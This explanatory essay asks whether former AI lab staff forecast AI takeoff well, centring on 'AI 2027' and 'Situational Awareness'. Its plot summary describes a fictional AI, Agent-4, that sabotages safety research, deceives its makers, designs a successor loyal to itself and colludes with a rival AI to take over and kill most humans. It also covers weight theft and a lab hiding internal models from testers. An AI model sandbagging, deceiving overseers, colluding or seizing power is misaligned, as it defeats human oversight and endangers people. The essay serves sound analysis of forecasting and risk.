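# Former AI Lab Employees as Authors of AI Takeoff Scenarios

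## The authors, their jobs at the labs, and the scenarios they wrote

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years. Two of the most widely read accounts of a fast takeoff came from people who had recently worked at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, and a year later the five-person team he led published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI learns to do AI research.

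Labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both men were insiders, meaning current or former lab employees. Someone who has worked at a lab may know things about how AI gets built, and how a lab makes decisions, that an outsider can't learn from published papers. Or the job may incline a forecaster to assume that one company will decide the outcome, and to give little weight to governments, rival firms and physical limits.

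### Takeoff and the feedback loop

Both works depend on research automation, in which AI systems do AI research by coding, running experiments and choosing what to try. A lab that automates this work gets better AI sooner, and the better AI then does the next round of research faster or does parts of it that the earlier system could not. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explains that recursive self-improvement is the common name for a process in which AI systems design, train and deploy their own more capable successors. Parts of this loop already exist. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

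Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) measure the loop in *AI 2027* with a research speed-up, which is how many times faster progress runs with AI help than without it. If a lab does as much research in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without, the speed-up is 1.5. The number covers only better algorithms, which they take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power (compute), and software researchers cannot make chips arrive sooner. So when their fictional company reaches a tenfold speed-up on algorithms, its overall progress runs only about five times faster. Compute is then a bottleneck, meaning that it limits overall progress however much the other inputs grow.

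The speed-up is also relative to the existing pace of progress. If the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, a hundredfold speed-up would make it halve every 3.65 days. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect perhaps five to ten such halvings before diminishing returns and hard limits stop the process, so with AI, progress would reach those limits sooner but not get past them.

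How the loop turns years into months is clearest in one of their estimates, which appears in the portion of the text that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted with Kokotajlo's permission. It concerns the gap between two milestones. A superhuman coder can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the thinking work of AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that humans working alone would need about 3.5 years to get from the first to the second. They then assume a speed-up of 5 at the start of the gap and 25 at the end, growing exponentially in between. If *x* is the share of the gap already behind the lab, the speed-up is 5 × 5^*x*, and the time needed is

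3.5 years × ∫₀¹ d*x* / (5 × 5^*x*) = 3.5 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.35 years,

or a little over four months. Their own median is about four months, so this simple reading of the model fits. The result is only as good as the two inputs, the 3.5 years and the range from 5 to 25, and the authors call all these numbers highly uncertain. Halve the speed-ups and the same gap takes more than eight months.

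### The authors and how they left

Kokotajlo studied philosophy before he joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, working on the rules, policies and institutions around AI rather than the models themselves. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting rapid product development ahead of safety. Patel recounts in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that Kokotajlo rejected a non-disparagement clause when he left, at the risk of losing millions in equity. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he had already written a scenario, a dated story of how events could unfold. His group followed "AI 2027" in July 2026 with a scenario in which the world chooses a slower path, which Axios previewed in *First look* (2026).

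Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, aged nineteen. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which sought ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans would follow human intentions. This was technical safety work, separate from the teams that make the models more capable. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says he lost his job for asking outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information. He later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

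Aschenbrenner wrote "Situational Awareness" under his name alone. "AI 2027" has five authors, and Kokotajlo is the only one whose biography on the project's website lists a job at a lab. Eli Lifland co-founded AI Digest, worked on the robustness of AI systems, and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Romeo Dean was finishing a combined bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard and had been a policy fellow. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material as a readable story.

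"AI 2027" is thus a poor example of a scenario based only on lab experience. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "experience at OpenAI" as an input alongside trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played run-throughs of the events) and comments from more than a hundred people. Readers cannot tell from the text which plot points came from Kokotajlo's two years at OpenAI and which came from a tabletop exercise.

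### The plot of "AI 2027"

The scenario centers on OpenBrain, a company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out any real lab. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. Late in 2025 OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, hoping to stay ahead of its American rivals and of China, whose leading company in the story is DeepCent. OpenBrain then uses each system to help build the next.

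| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Ability | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Fast at well-specified coding, bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | Does most of the research; most human staff no longer contribute | 10 |
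| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |

Much of this happens out of public view. OpenBrain uses its models inside the company before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know Agent-2's full abilities. In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a weaker, cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

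China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute and has gathered its best researchers around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it. They use the credentials of an OpenBrain employee, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, and copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers. The copying is slow enough to avoid a spike in network traffic and takes under two hours. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By late summer DeepCent is two months behind, which counts against every later argument for caution.

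The crisis comes with Agent-4, which OpenBrain trained mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only in small part to be honest. As a result, it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones the company meant to give it. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which would make sense if it had been spending effort on doing that research badly. Probes also suggest that its internal activity often concerns deception and AI takeover when its task gives no reason for this. Neither finding proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, because each has an innocent explanation. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested but worry that this would give China the lead.

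In October 2027 a whistleblower passes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House, afraid of both the AI and the company's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain executives. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. It splits 6–4, and the story has two endings, depending on which side has the six votes.

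In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Officials and generals find Agent-5 so useful that they give it more and more authority. The United States and China each let their AIs direct a military build-up. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty whose real terms serve the AIs rather than their governments. Their jointly built successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons in mid-2030, once it no longer needs people.

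In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and convince the leadership to shut the system down. The company then builds weaker models that reason in readable English, giving up much of its speed-up. The first of these models provides a 20-fold speed-up, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. A superintelligence, an AI far better than the best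 humans at every kind of thinking, arrives in April 2028 and does what its owners want. It strikes a bargain with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. A committee of executives and officials then controls the future and, fortunately for humanity, uses its power mostly well.

Alexander said in the interview with Patel that the detail was meant to supply the "transitional fossils" between the chatbots the public had seen and the AGI that heads of labs were predicting within a few years. He said he and his colleagues also wanted to be right, which was the hard part. The story's date was the year the authors considered most likely at the time of publication, but their median estimates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. They thought the later stages could run up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would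 happen next, and added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful branch. They say neither ending is a recommendation.

### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is a 165-page argument rather than a story, and each conclusion serves as the premise for the next. Buteau, in *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place*, summarizes its main steps: progress in models leads to AGI, AGI leads to automated AI research, and automated research leads to superintelligence.

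Aschenbrenner begins by extrapolating from the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he compares to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He attributes the jump to three trends. Labs have roughly tripled the compute they use each year, and algorithms have become more efficient at about the same rate, which together give about a factor of ten a year. Labs have also been "unhobbling" their models, his word for changes that let a model use the ability it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out long tasks. If all three trends continue, he expects another jump of the same size by 2027, and he therefore calls AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

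The same feedback loop leads from AGI to superintelligence. Labs could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI to do AI research, and Aschenbrenner thinks they might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That would be at least a tenfold speed-up, and OpenBrain reaches tenfold in June 2027.

Aschenbrenner writes that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones, and he expects American electricity production to grow by tens of percent before the decade ends. He wants labs to guard their secrets far better against China. He considers the problem of controlling AI smarter than its makers, which his old team worked on, unsolved but solvable. He predicts that the US government will have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he does not believe a start-up can be trusted with superintelligence.

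Aschenbrenner's last prediction is that the government will take over the labs. "AI 2027" instead keeps the company in charge, or at least leaves it half the seats. The takeover prediction also rests on more assumptions than his others. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that a takeover makes sense only if capabilities rise quickly, the military stakes are decisive and the AI stays controllable. He finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on what political coalitions will do.

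Aschenbrenner claims an insider's authority. Rose-Hulman's course slides, *Situational Awareness* (2024), reproduce a passage in which he says that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, most of them in San Francisco and at the labs. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes his work as a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations that contains a lot of speculation.

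### Later warnings, and the kinds of insider

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places him on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training. He resigned over recursive self-improvement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his charge that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. By then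 his post had more than 115 million views. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead, who had not resigned, echoed the concern and admitted that the company has no clear solution.

Paul Christiano is harder to classify. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and that ChatGPT depends on. Between 2024 and 2026 he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now runs the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, dates both OpenAI appointments to September 2026. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally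 sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures he gave in Toronto that November. Speaking for himself and not for the Foundation, he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

His argument that AI will advance quickly starts from mathematics, where he thought AI had just produced more in a single month than the previous decade had. He asked his audience to imagine the same in machine learning, though BetaKit reports that he granted machine learning is messier and runs into more compute bottlenecks. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises a podcast in which he saw a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Fakti reports that he does not claim to have a quantitative model behind the takeover risk. The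 second lecture is a warning that sketches how a takeover could unfold, in far less detail than "AI 2027".

The insiders have less in common than the label suggests. Of the two who wrote at length about the whole course of a takeoff, one worked in governance and the other in safety research. Coxon, whose job was closest to making models more capable, wrote a resignation statement. Christiano's employment at OpenAI ended before ChatGPT existed, so whatever he knows about the company's current research comes from government service and a board seat.

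| Author | Lab job | Kind of job | Years at the lab | Position when the work appeared | Work and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, governance division, OpenAI | Governance | 2022 to April 2024 | Left (resigned) | "AI 2027" (lead author), April 2025 |
| Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean | None in their published biographies | – | – | Outside the labs | "AI 2027" (co-authors), April 2025 |
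| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment team, OpenAI | Technical (safety) | Until April 2024 | Left (dismissed) | "Situational Awareness", June 2024 |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining team, Anthropic; earlier research at OpenAI | Technical | Three years across both, until September 2026 | Left (resigned) | Resignation posts, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's alignment lead | Head of alignment work | Technical (safety) | Current | Still employed | Public comments, September 2026 |
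| Paul Christiano | Researcher, OpenAI | Technical (safety) | 2017 to 2021 | Left as an employee; on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Hinton Lectures, November 2026 |

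## The case that lab experience makes a forecast better

Working at a lab improves a forecast only if the forecaster learned something there that outsiders can't find out. For that to help readers, three things must all be true: the facts that decide how a takeoff would go are not public, people who have worked at a lab know them, and those people can pass them on. A former employee who knows the facts but isn't allowed to publish them doesn't help readers unless the knowledge reaches them in some other form.

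### The argument from non-public knowledge

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), asking for protection when they criticise their employers. They write that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are, and that the companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

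Unreleased models matter to a takeoff forecast because how much AI speeds up a lab's research depends on the best model its staff can use. Release dates are a poor guide to how good that model is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and colleagues think China was more than a month behind, since OpenAI had presumably built something about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

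A lab can also speed up its research without buying new chips by moving existing ones from serving customers to running experiments, and outsiders may not notice for months. The forecast behind "AI 2027" depends on such a move. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading company will raise the share of its compute used for research experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027.

The outcome of "AI 2027" depends on what OpenBrain does after its safety team asks to shelve a model. Someone who has watched executives answer such requests should be better able to predict the reply than someone who has only read a company's published policies.

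Hilton and colleagues also claim that insiders know these things. They write that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies to account. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were founded on the idea of building superintelligence, and that their staff had been discussing it for years. An outsider who takes such talk for marketing will misjudge how the labs will spend their money.

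Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the claim. He counts himself among the "few hundred people" who he thinks can see what is coming, and The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes his essay series as widely read in policy circles. He says this group predicted the recent advances correctly because they trusted the trendlines. But anyone can look up those trendlines, so working among such people at most makes it easier to take the trends seriously.

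The letter was also not written to defend forecasts. An employee can warn the public after learning one fact about the present, such as that the company skipped a safety test, but a forecaster needs to know how things will change over several years, and what an employee knows goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI a year before "AI 2027" appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI began tracking how many experiments each of its researchers runs, and that the number reached a record in mid-August 2026. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both left nine months before the tracking began, so neither could have seen the data as an employee, and readers of Fortune have known something about it since September 2026.

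### What former staff may disclose

Two kinds of contract limit what people can say after they leave a lab. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement covers the company's internal information, and a non-disparagement agreement covers criticism of the company, even when it uses only public facts. OpenAI used both. Whistleblower Network News notes that the open letter followed the revelation that it did, and TechRepublic reports that the news about OpenAI's agreements with departing employees came out about two weeks before the letter.

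Hilton and colleagues complain that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws are little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks aren't yet regulated. Some of the signers feared retaliation. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer for some of the signers, discusses the case in the podcast *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024).

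The signers asked the labs for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away financial benefits the employee has already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

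The exception for trade secrets limits how much the four demands could help forecasting. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The way a lab divides its compute would probably count, and so would an unpublished training method that has started to work. A lab that accepted all four demands could still forbid former employees to publish the numbers forecasters most want. The demands would help with evidence of danger, such as a failed safety test, which was the signers' concern.

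Current employees have even less freedom. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo to its policy team a year after he published his 2021 scenario, and that he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He had promised a sequel covering 2027 and later years, and leaving let him publish it. However, refusing a non-disparagement clause doesn't normally release a former employee from the duty to keep company information confidential.

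Aschenbrenner writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, "Situational Awareness" draws only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, his readers get his judgement and some of what people in the industry were saying to each other, but none of OpenAI's internal data.

### How much of "AI 2027" needed an insider

One way to test the value of lab experience is to ask whether an outsider who had read widely by April 2025 could have written a given part of the story. The table applies this test to eight parts.

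| Element of the story | What an outsider could use by April 2025 | Where it seems to come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's best models stay inside the company for months | The gap between o1's development and its release; years of discussion among safety researchers | Public knowledge; the widening of the gap is the authors' judgement |
| The split of compute between training, experiments and customers | Press reports on OpenAI's costs; public statements about usage | The authors' modelling |
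| Security too weak to stop a foreign state | RAND's scale of security levels; Aschenbrenner's essay | Public knowledge plus the authors' estimates |
| Automating coding before the rest of research | The labs' visible focus on coding | Public knowledge |
| Leaders discount the safety team's warnings | Departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 | Public knowledge; the tone of the dispute may come from lab experience |
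| OpenBrain defines "deployment" so that British testers never see its internal models | Press reports of testing agreements between labs and governments | The authors' judgement, and the kind of thing a governance job would suggest |
| A joint Oversight Committee of officials and executives | No close counterpart | The authors' judgement |
| A whistleblower gives a memo to the *New York Times* | The open letter and Kokotajlo's own break with OpenAI | Public knowledge |

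The compute figures are the best place to look for inside information, because OpenAI's real numbers were secret and Kokotajlo had worked there. The compute forecast shows no sign of those numbers. Dean, who wrote the forecast, is one of the four who list no lab job. He writes that all his estimates rest on public information, which he calls scarce and uncertain, and he describes his figures for how a lab uses its compute as a best guess.

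Dean estimates the customers' share of OpenAI's 2024 compute at 33%. He puts the rest at 40% for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic training data, 4% for experiments, 2% for monitoring and 1% for giving its own researchers AI assistance. He checks the 33% by working out how much text it would let OpenAI's models process in a day and comparing that with a public post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating 100 billion words a day. The two roughly agree once he scales Altman's figure up for later growth. He checks the 1% by dividing it among an assumed 1,000 employees, which gives each about 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, or about 16 minutes of output. He thinks this is reasonable. Someone who had worked at OpenAI that spring could have told him roughly how much the staff used the models. Kokotajlo may have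 done so, but Dean reports only the arithmetic.

An outside estimate of the share of compute spent on experiments is higher than Dean's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, had estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In Dean's figures, everything except customers and monitoring makes up 65% of the total, and experiments account for only 4 of those 65 points. Adding synthetic data and AI assistance raises this to 25 points, or 38% of the 65. The categories may not match, since some of what Dean counts as training could be what Epoch AI counts as experiments.

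If more than half of those 65 points already went to research in 2024, research used about a third of all OpenAI's compute that year, close to the 35% that Dean's leading company reaches only in late 2027. This matters to the plot because the lab would then have much less to gain from shifting its chips towards experiments.

*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) uses a wider range of evidence. It starts from a five-level scale published by RAND, on which level 5 can withstand the most capable states. Dean puts OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, which means that professional hackers making opportunistic attacks would fail but a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee might succeed. He assumes that about 1,000 employees handle model weights daily, and that about 0.5% of the staff with access to secrets are passing them to an adversary, roughly the rate of spies among the top 1,000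 people on the Manhattan Project. Some of his other estimates draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. If some of them worked at labs, the forecast drew on their knowledge without needing a lab employee as an author.

"AI 2027" also links to Aschenbrenner's chapter on lab security where it introduces Chinese spies inside OpenBrain, so the two works aren't independent evidence that the labs are easy to steal from.

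Some small details sound like memories of working at a lab. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security and mostly can't introduce policies that might slow research. Employees party and share houses with people from rival labs. When safety researchers worry about Agent-3, the general attitude is that the company takes the concerns seriously, has a team investigating, and expects the doubters to prove their case. Later the chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise under which work continues at almost full speed. None of this is secret, and a good novelist could have made it up, but this is the part of the text where lab experience is the most natural explanation.

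The broad pattern of the safety dispute was already public. By June 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both left, and VentureBeat reported that the company had set up a new Safety and Security Committee made up largely of its own board members. Later Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning* quotes Brundage's view that no lab was ready for AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues define OpenBrain's alignment team as whoever is working on the problems Superalignment worked on. Similarly, Lifland told the Lawfare podcast that the labs' focus on coding was less a prediction than an observation.

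Lab experience is less help with the Oversight Committee. OpenAI's committee consisted of its own people, whereas the one in the story includes both officials and executives. It grows out of a military contract, which Kokotajlo and colleagues chose in order to have something concrete, though they admit they are not at all confident that it is the most likely way to finance such a partnership. So a former OpenAI employee knows little more than anyone else about the committee that makes the story's most important decision, the vote that determines its ending.

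None of the eight elements required a fact that only an employee could have known. Kokotajlo could still have used inside knowledge to reject bad drafts and implausible numbers without revealing anything confidential. I suspect most of the benefit, if there was any, came from this, but readers have to take it on trust because the finished text would look the same either way.

### Doing the work and talking with those who do it

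How far to trust such a filter depends on what Kokotajlo could learn. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two relevant kinds of expertise in a 2002 paper and their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can't do it but can discuss it competently because they have spent a long time with those who do. Collins and Evans rank interactional expertise above what someone can learn by reading the field's papers, since a reader can't tell from the papers which results specialists take seriously.

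Collins used himself as an example. He had spent decades studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in one test he and a physicist both answered technical questions in writing. Most of the specialists who read the answers couldn't tell which were his, even though he couldn't have built a detector.

Kokotajlo's job gave him interactional expertise in AI research. He worked on governance and, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, on forecasting AI and evaluating dangerous capabilities. Aschenbrenner did technical research, so he had contributory expertise in safety work, but he knew about training the largest models mostly through colleagues. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he had contributory expertise in the work that a takeoff would automate.

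The kind of expertise that matters depends on the question. On the Lawfare podcast, Lifland described AI research as a cycle in which researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. To estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed this up, a forecaster needs to know how much of the cycle is spent coding and how much is spent waiting for chips. A researcher knows this from daily work, while a colleague in governance relies on second-hand accounts, which may still be accurate.

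Governance staff are better placed to forecast how a lab will conduct itself. They deal with what the lab promises governments and what the wording of those promises leaves out, while many engineers never see those documents. In "AI 2027", for example, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government never learns about the important models, which OpenBrain uses internally. Kokotajlo's governance experience is therefore more useful for forecasting how a lab might evade a commitment than for judging whether AI would double or quadruple the pace of research in March 2027.

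People can acquire interactional expertise without a lab job. Someone who lives with lab researchers in San Francisco and goes to their parties may pick up much of it, and so may a forecaster who interviews dozens of them. No lab job gives contributory expertise in takeoffs, because nobody has been through one. The closest available skill is forecasting. Lifland earned his reputation as a forecaster outside the labs, and Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario before OpenAI hired him.

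### What giving up money proves

People who trust Kokotajlo often point to what he was willing to lose. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and accounts differ on whether he lost his equity as a result. An interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, said the refusal meant giving up millions of dollars in equity. Sözcü, retelling a different interview, says he risked losing about $2 million in shares but kept them. OpenAI backed down after an outcry online and protests from employees.

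The two accounts are consistent if the host was describing the choice and left out the outcome. Only the choice bears on his sincerity. Unless he expected OpenAI to give way, he was turning down about $2 million to stay free to criticise it, and someone only pretending to be worried would probably have signed.

Sincerity and accuracy come apart, though, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 30% of employees who believe a warning would refuse such a deal, and only 1% of those who don't. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the person believes the warning by 30. Now suppose that what employees see at work would convince 40% of them if the warning were true and 20% if it were false. The chance that a given employee refuses is then

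0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.126 if the warning is true, and

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068 if it is false.

The refusal multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 0.126/0.068, or about 1.9. If employees were equally likely to be convinced whether or not the warning was true, the refusal would not change those odds. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how well beliefs inside the lab track the truth, which the size of one person's sacrifice can't show.

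Kokotajlo risked the money for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he thought the company deserved criticism but much weaker evidence for any particular date for the intelligence explosion. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project in the summer of 2024 and its publication the following April, and Kokotajlo was presumably sincere both times.

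## The charge that lab experience distorts the story, and the replies

In August 2025, the blogger SE Gyges published a long, passage-by-passage critique of "AI 2027", charging that its forecasts are wrong in a predictable direction. He argues that the scenario is a version of OpenAI's investor pitch, although he thinks its authors mean well and doesn't believe Kokotajlo is promoting OpenAI on purpose.

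### Gyges's critique

Gyges starts from OpenAI's accounts. By his figures, the company took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 while trying to raise $40 billion. At that rate the new money would last about five years. He doubts that chatbot subscriptions can close the gap, because rivals sell similar products at similar prices. The spending makes sense only if future research will earn far more than anything OpenAI sells now, as it does in "AI 2027," where OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion and takes in $191 billion a year by October 2027.

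In *AI 2027 Response Followup*, Gyges distinguishes the ways money can bias a forecast. He does not allege payment, the crudest of these, and puts most weight on how money affects information. When a company profits from convincing people of something, its staff look for facts that support it, and its managers give time to projects that look promising and end the others. This can happen without anyone lying or planning it. Kokotajlo spent thousands of hours in this environment thinking about how OpenAI could come out ahead, and Gyges finds it easier to believe that this influenced him than that it didn't.

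Gyges gives much less weight to stock. He assumes Kokotajlo probably still had OpenAI shares or options, but calls this very weak evidence compared with Kokotajlo's record of criticising the company.

Gyges also thinks friends can influence a forecaster if enough of them depend on the same source of money. His example is Alexander, who once joked that the investor Peter Thiel was funding everyone doing something odd at the parties Alexander went to. "AI 2027" has a subplot in which an unnamed Vice President wins the 2028 election, and a line in which Thiel finally gets his flying car. Gyges reads both as flattery of Thiel and his ally J. D. Vance, and says he can't find a simpler explanation. The car has one, since Thiel is famous for complaining that the future had failed to deliver flying cars. One of the scenario's authors replied that the politicians were meant to show a bumbling government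 that lobbyists and chief executives easily outmaneuver. Alexander has never worked at a lab, so this part of the critique isn't about lab experience.

Gyges's central claim is that wherever the honest answer to a question is "maybe", the scenario takes the answer OpenAI would prefer. His examples come from all over the critique:

| Open question | Answer in "AI 2027" | Why OpenAI would like it |
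|---|---|---|
| Do benchmark scores track useful ability? | Mostly, with extra time added for the gap between test and job | High scores help to sell models |
| Will the scores keep rising on trend? | Yes, and the trend may steepen | It justifies spending ahead of revenue |
| Will coding AI speed up research much? | Yes, by half in early 2026 | Research spending pays for itself |
| Does compute decide who wins? | Largely | It favours whoever can raise the most money |
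| Can one company stay ahead? | Yes, by three to nine months | Investors have a reason to pick the leader |
| Will the government rein in the leader? | Late, and in one ending it sells rivals' compute to OpenBrain | Competitors disappear |

Gyges thinks this is unlikely to have happened by chance. That would be true if the questions were independent, since six fair coins all land heads only about once in 64 throws. But anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to believe that benchmarks measure something real, that progress will continue and that AI coders will speed up research. That one belief leads to the first three answers, and probably the fourth, and plenty of people who have never worked at a lab hold it. So those rows mostly show what was already clear, that the authors expect a fast takeoff.

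The last two rows are better evidence of whether working at OpenAI distorted the story, because a fast takeoff doesn't require either feature. It could happen with four labs about equally advanced, or with a government that took control early.

Much of the plot would also be strange in a pitch. OpenBrain loses its best model to spies, trains an AI that deceives it, and overrules its safety team. In one ending nearly everyone dies. Gyges replies by comparing Kokotajlo to someone who has recently left a religion and still holds most of its beliefs, so that his complaints revise the religion without rejecting it. That may be true of some people who leave labs, but it makes the charge hard to test, because no plot could have cleared the authors if praise of OpenBrain counts as loyalty and criticism counts as dissent within the faith.

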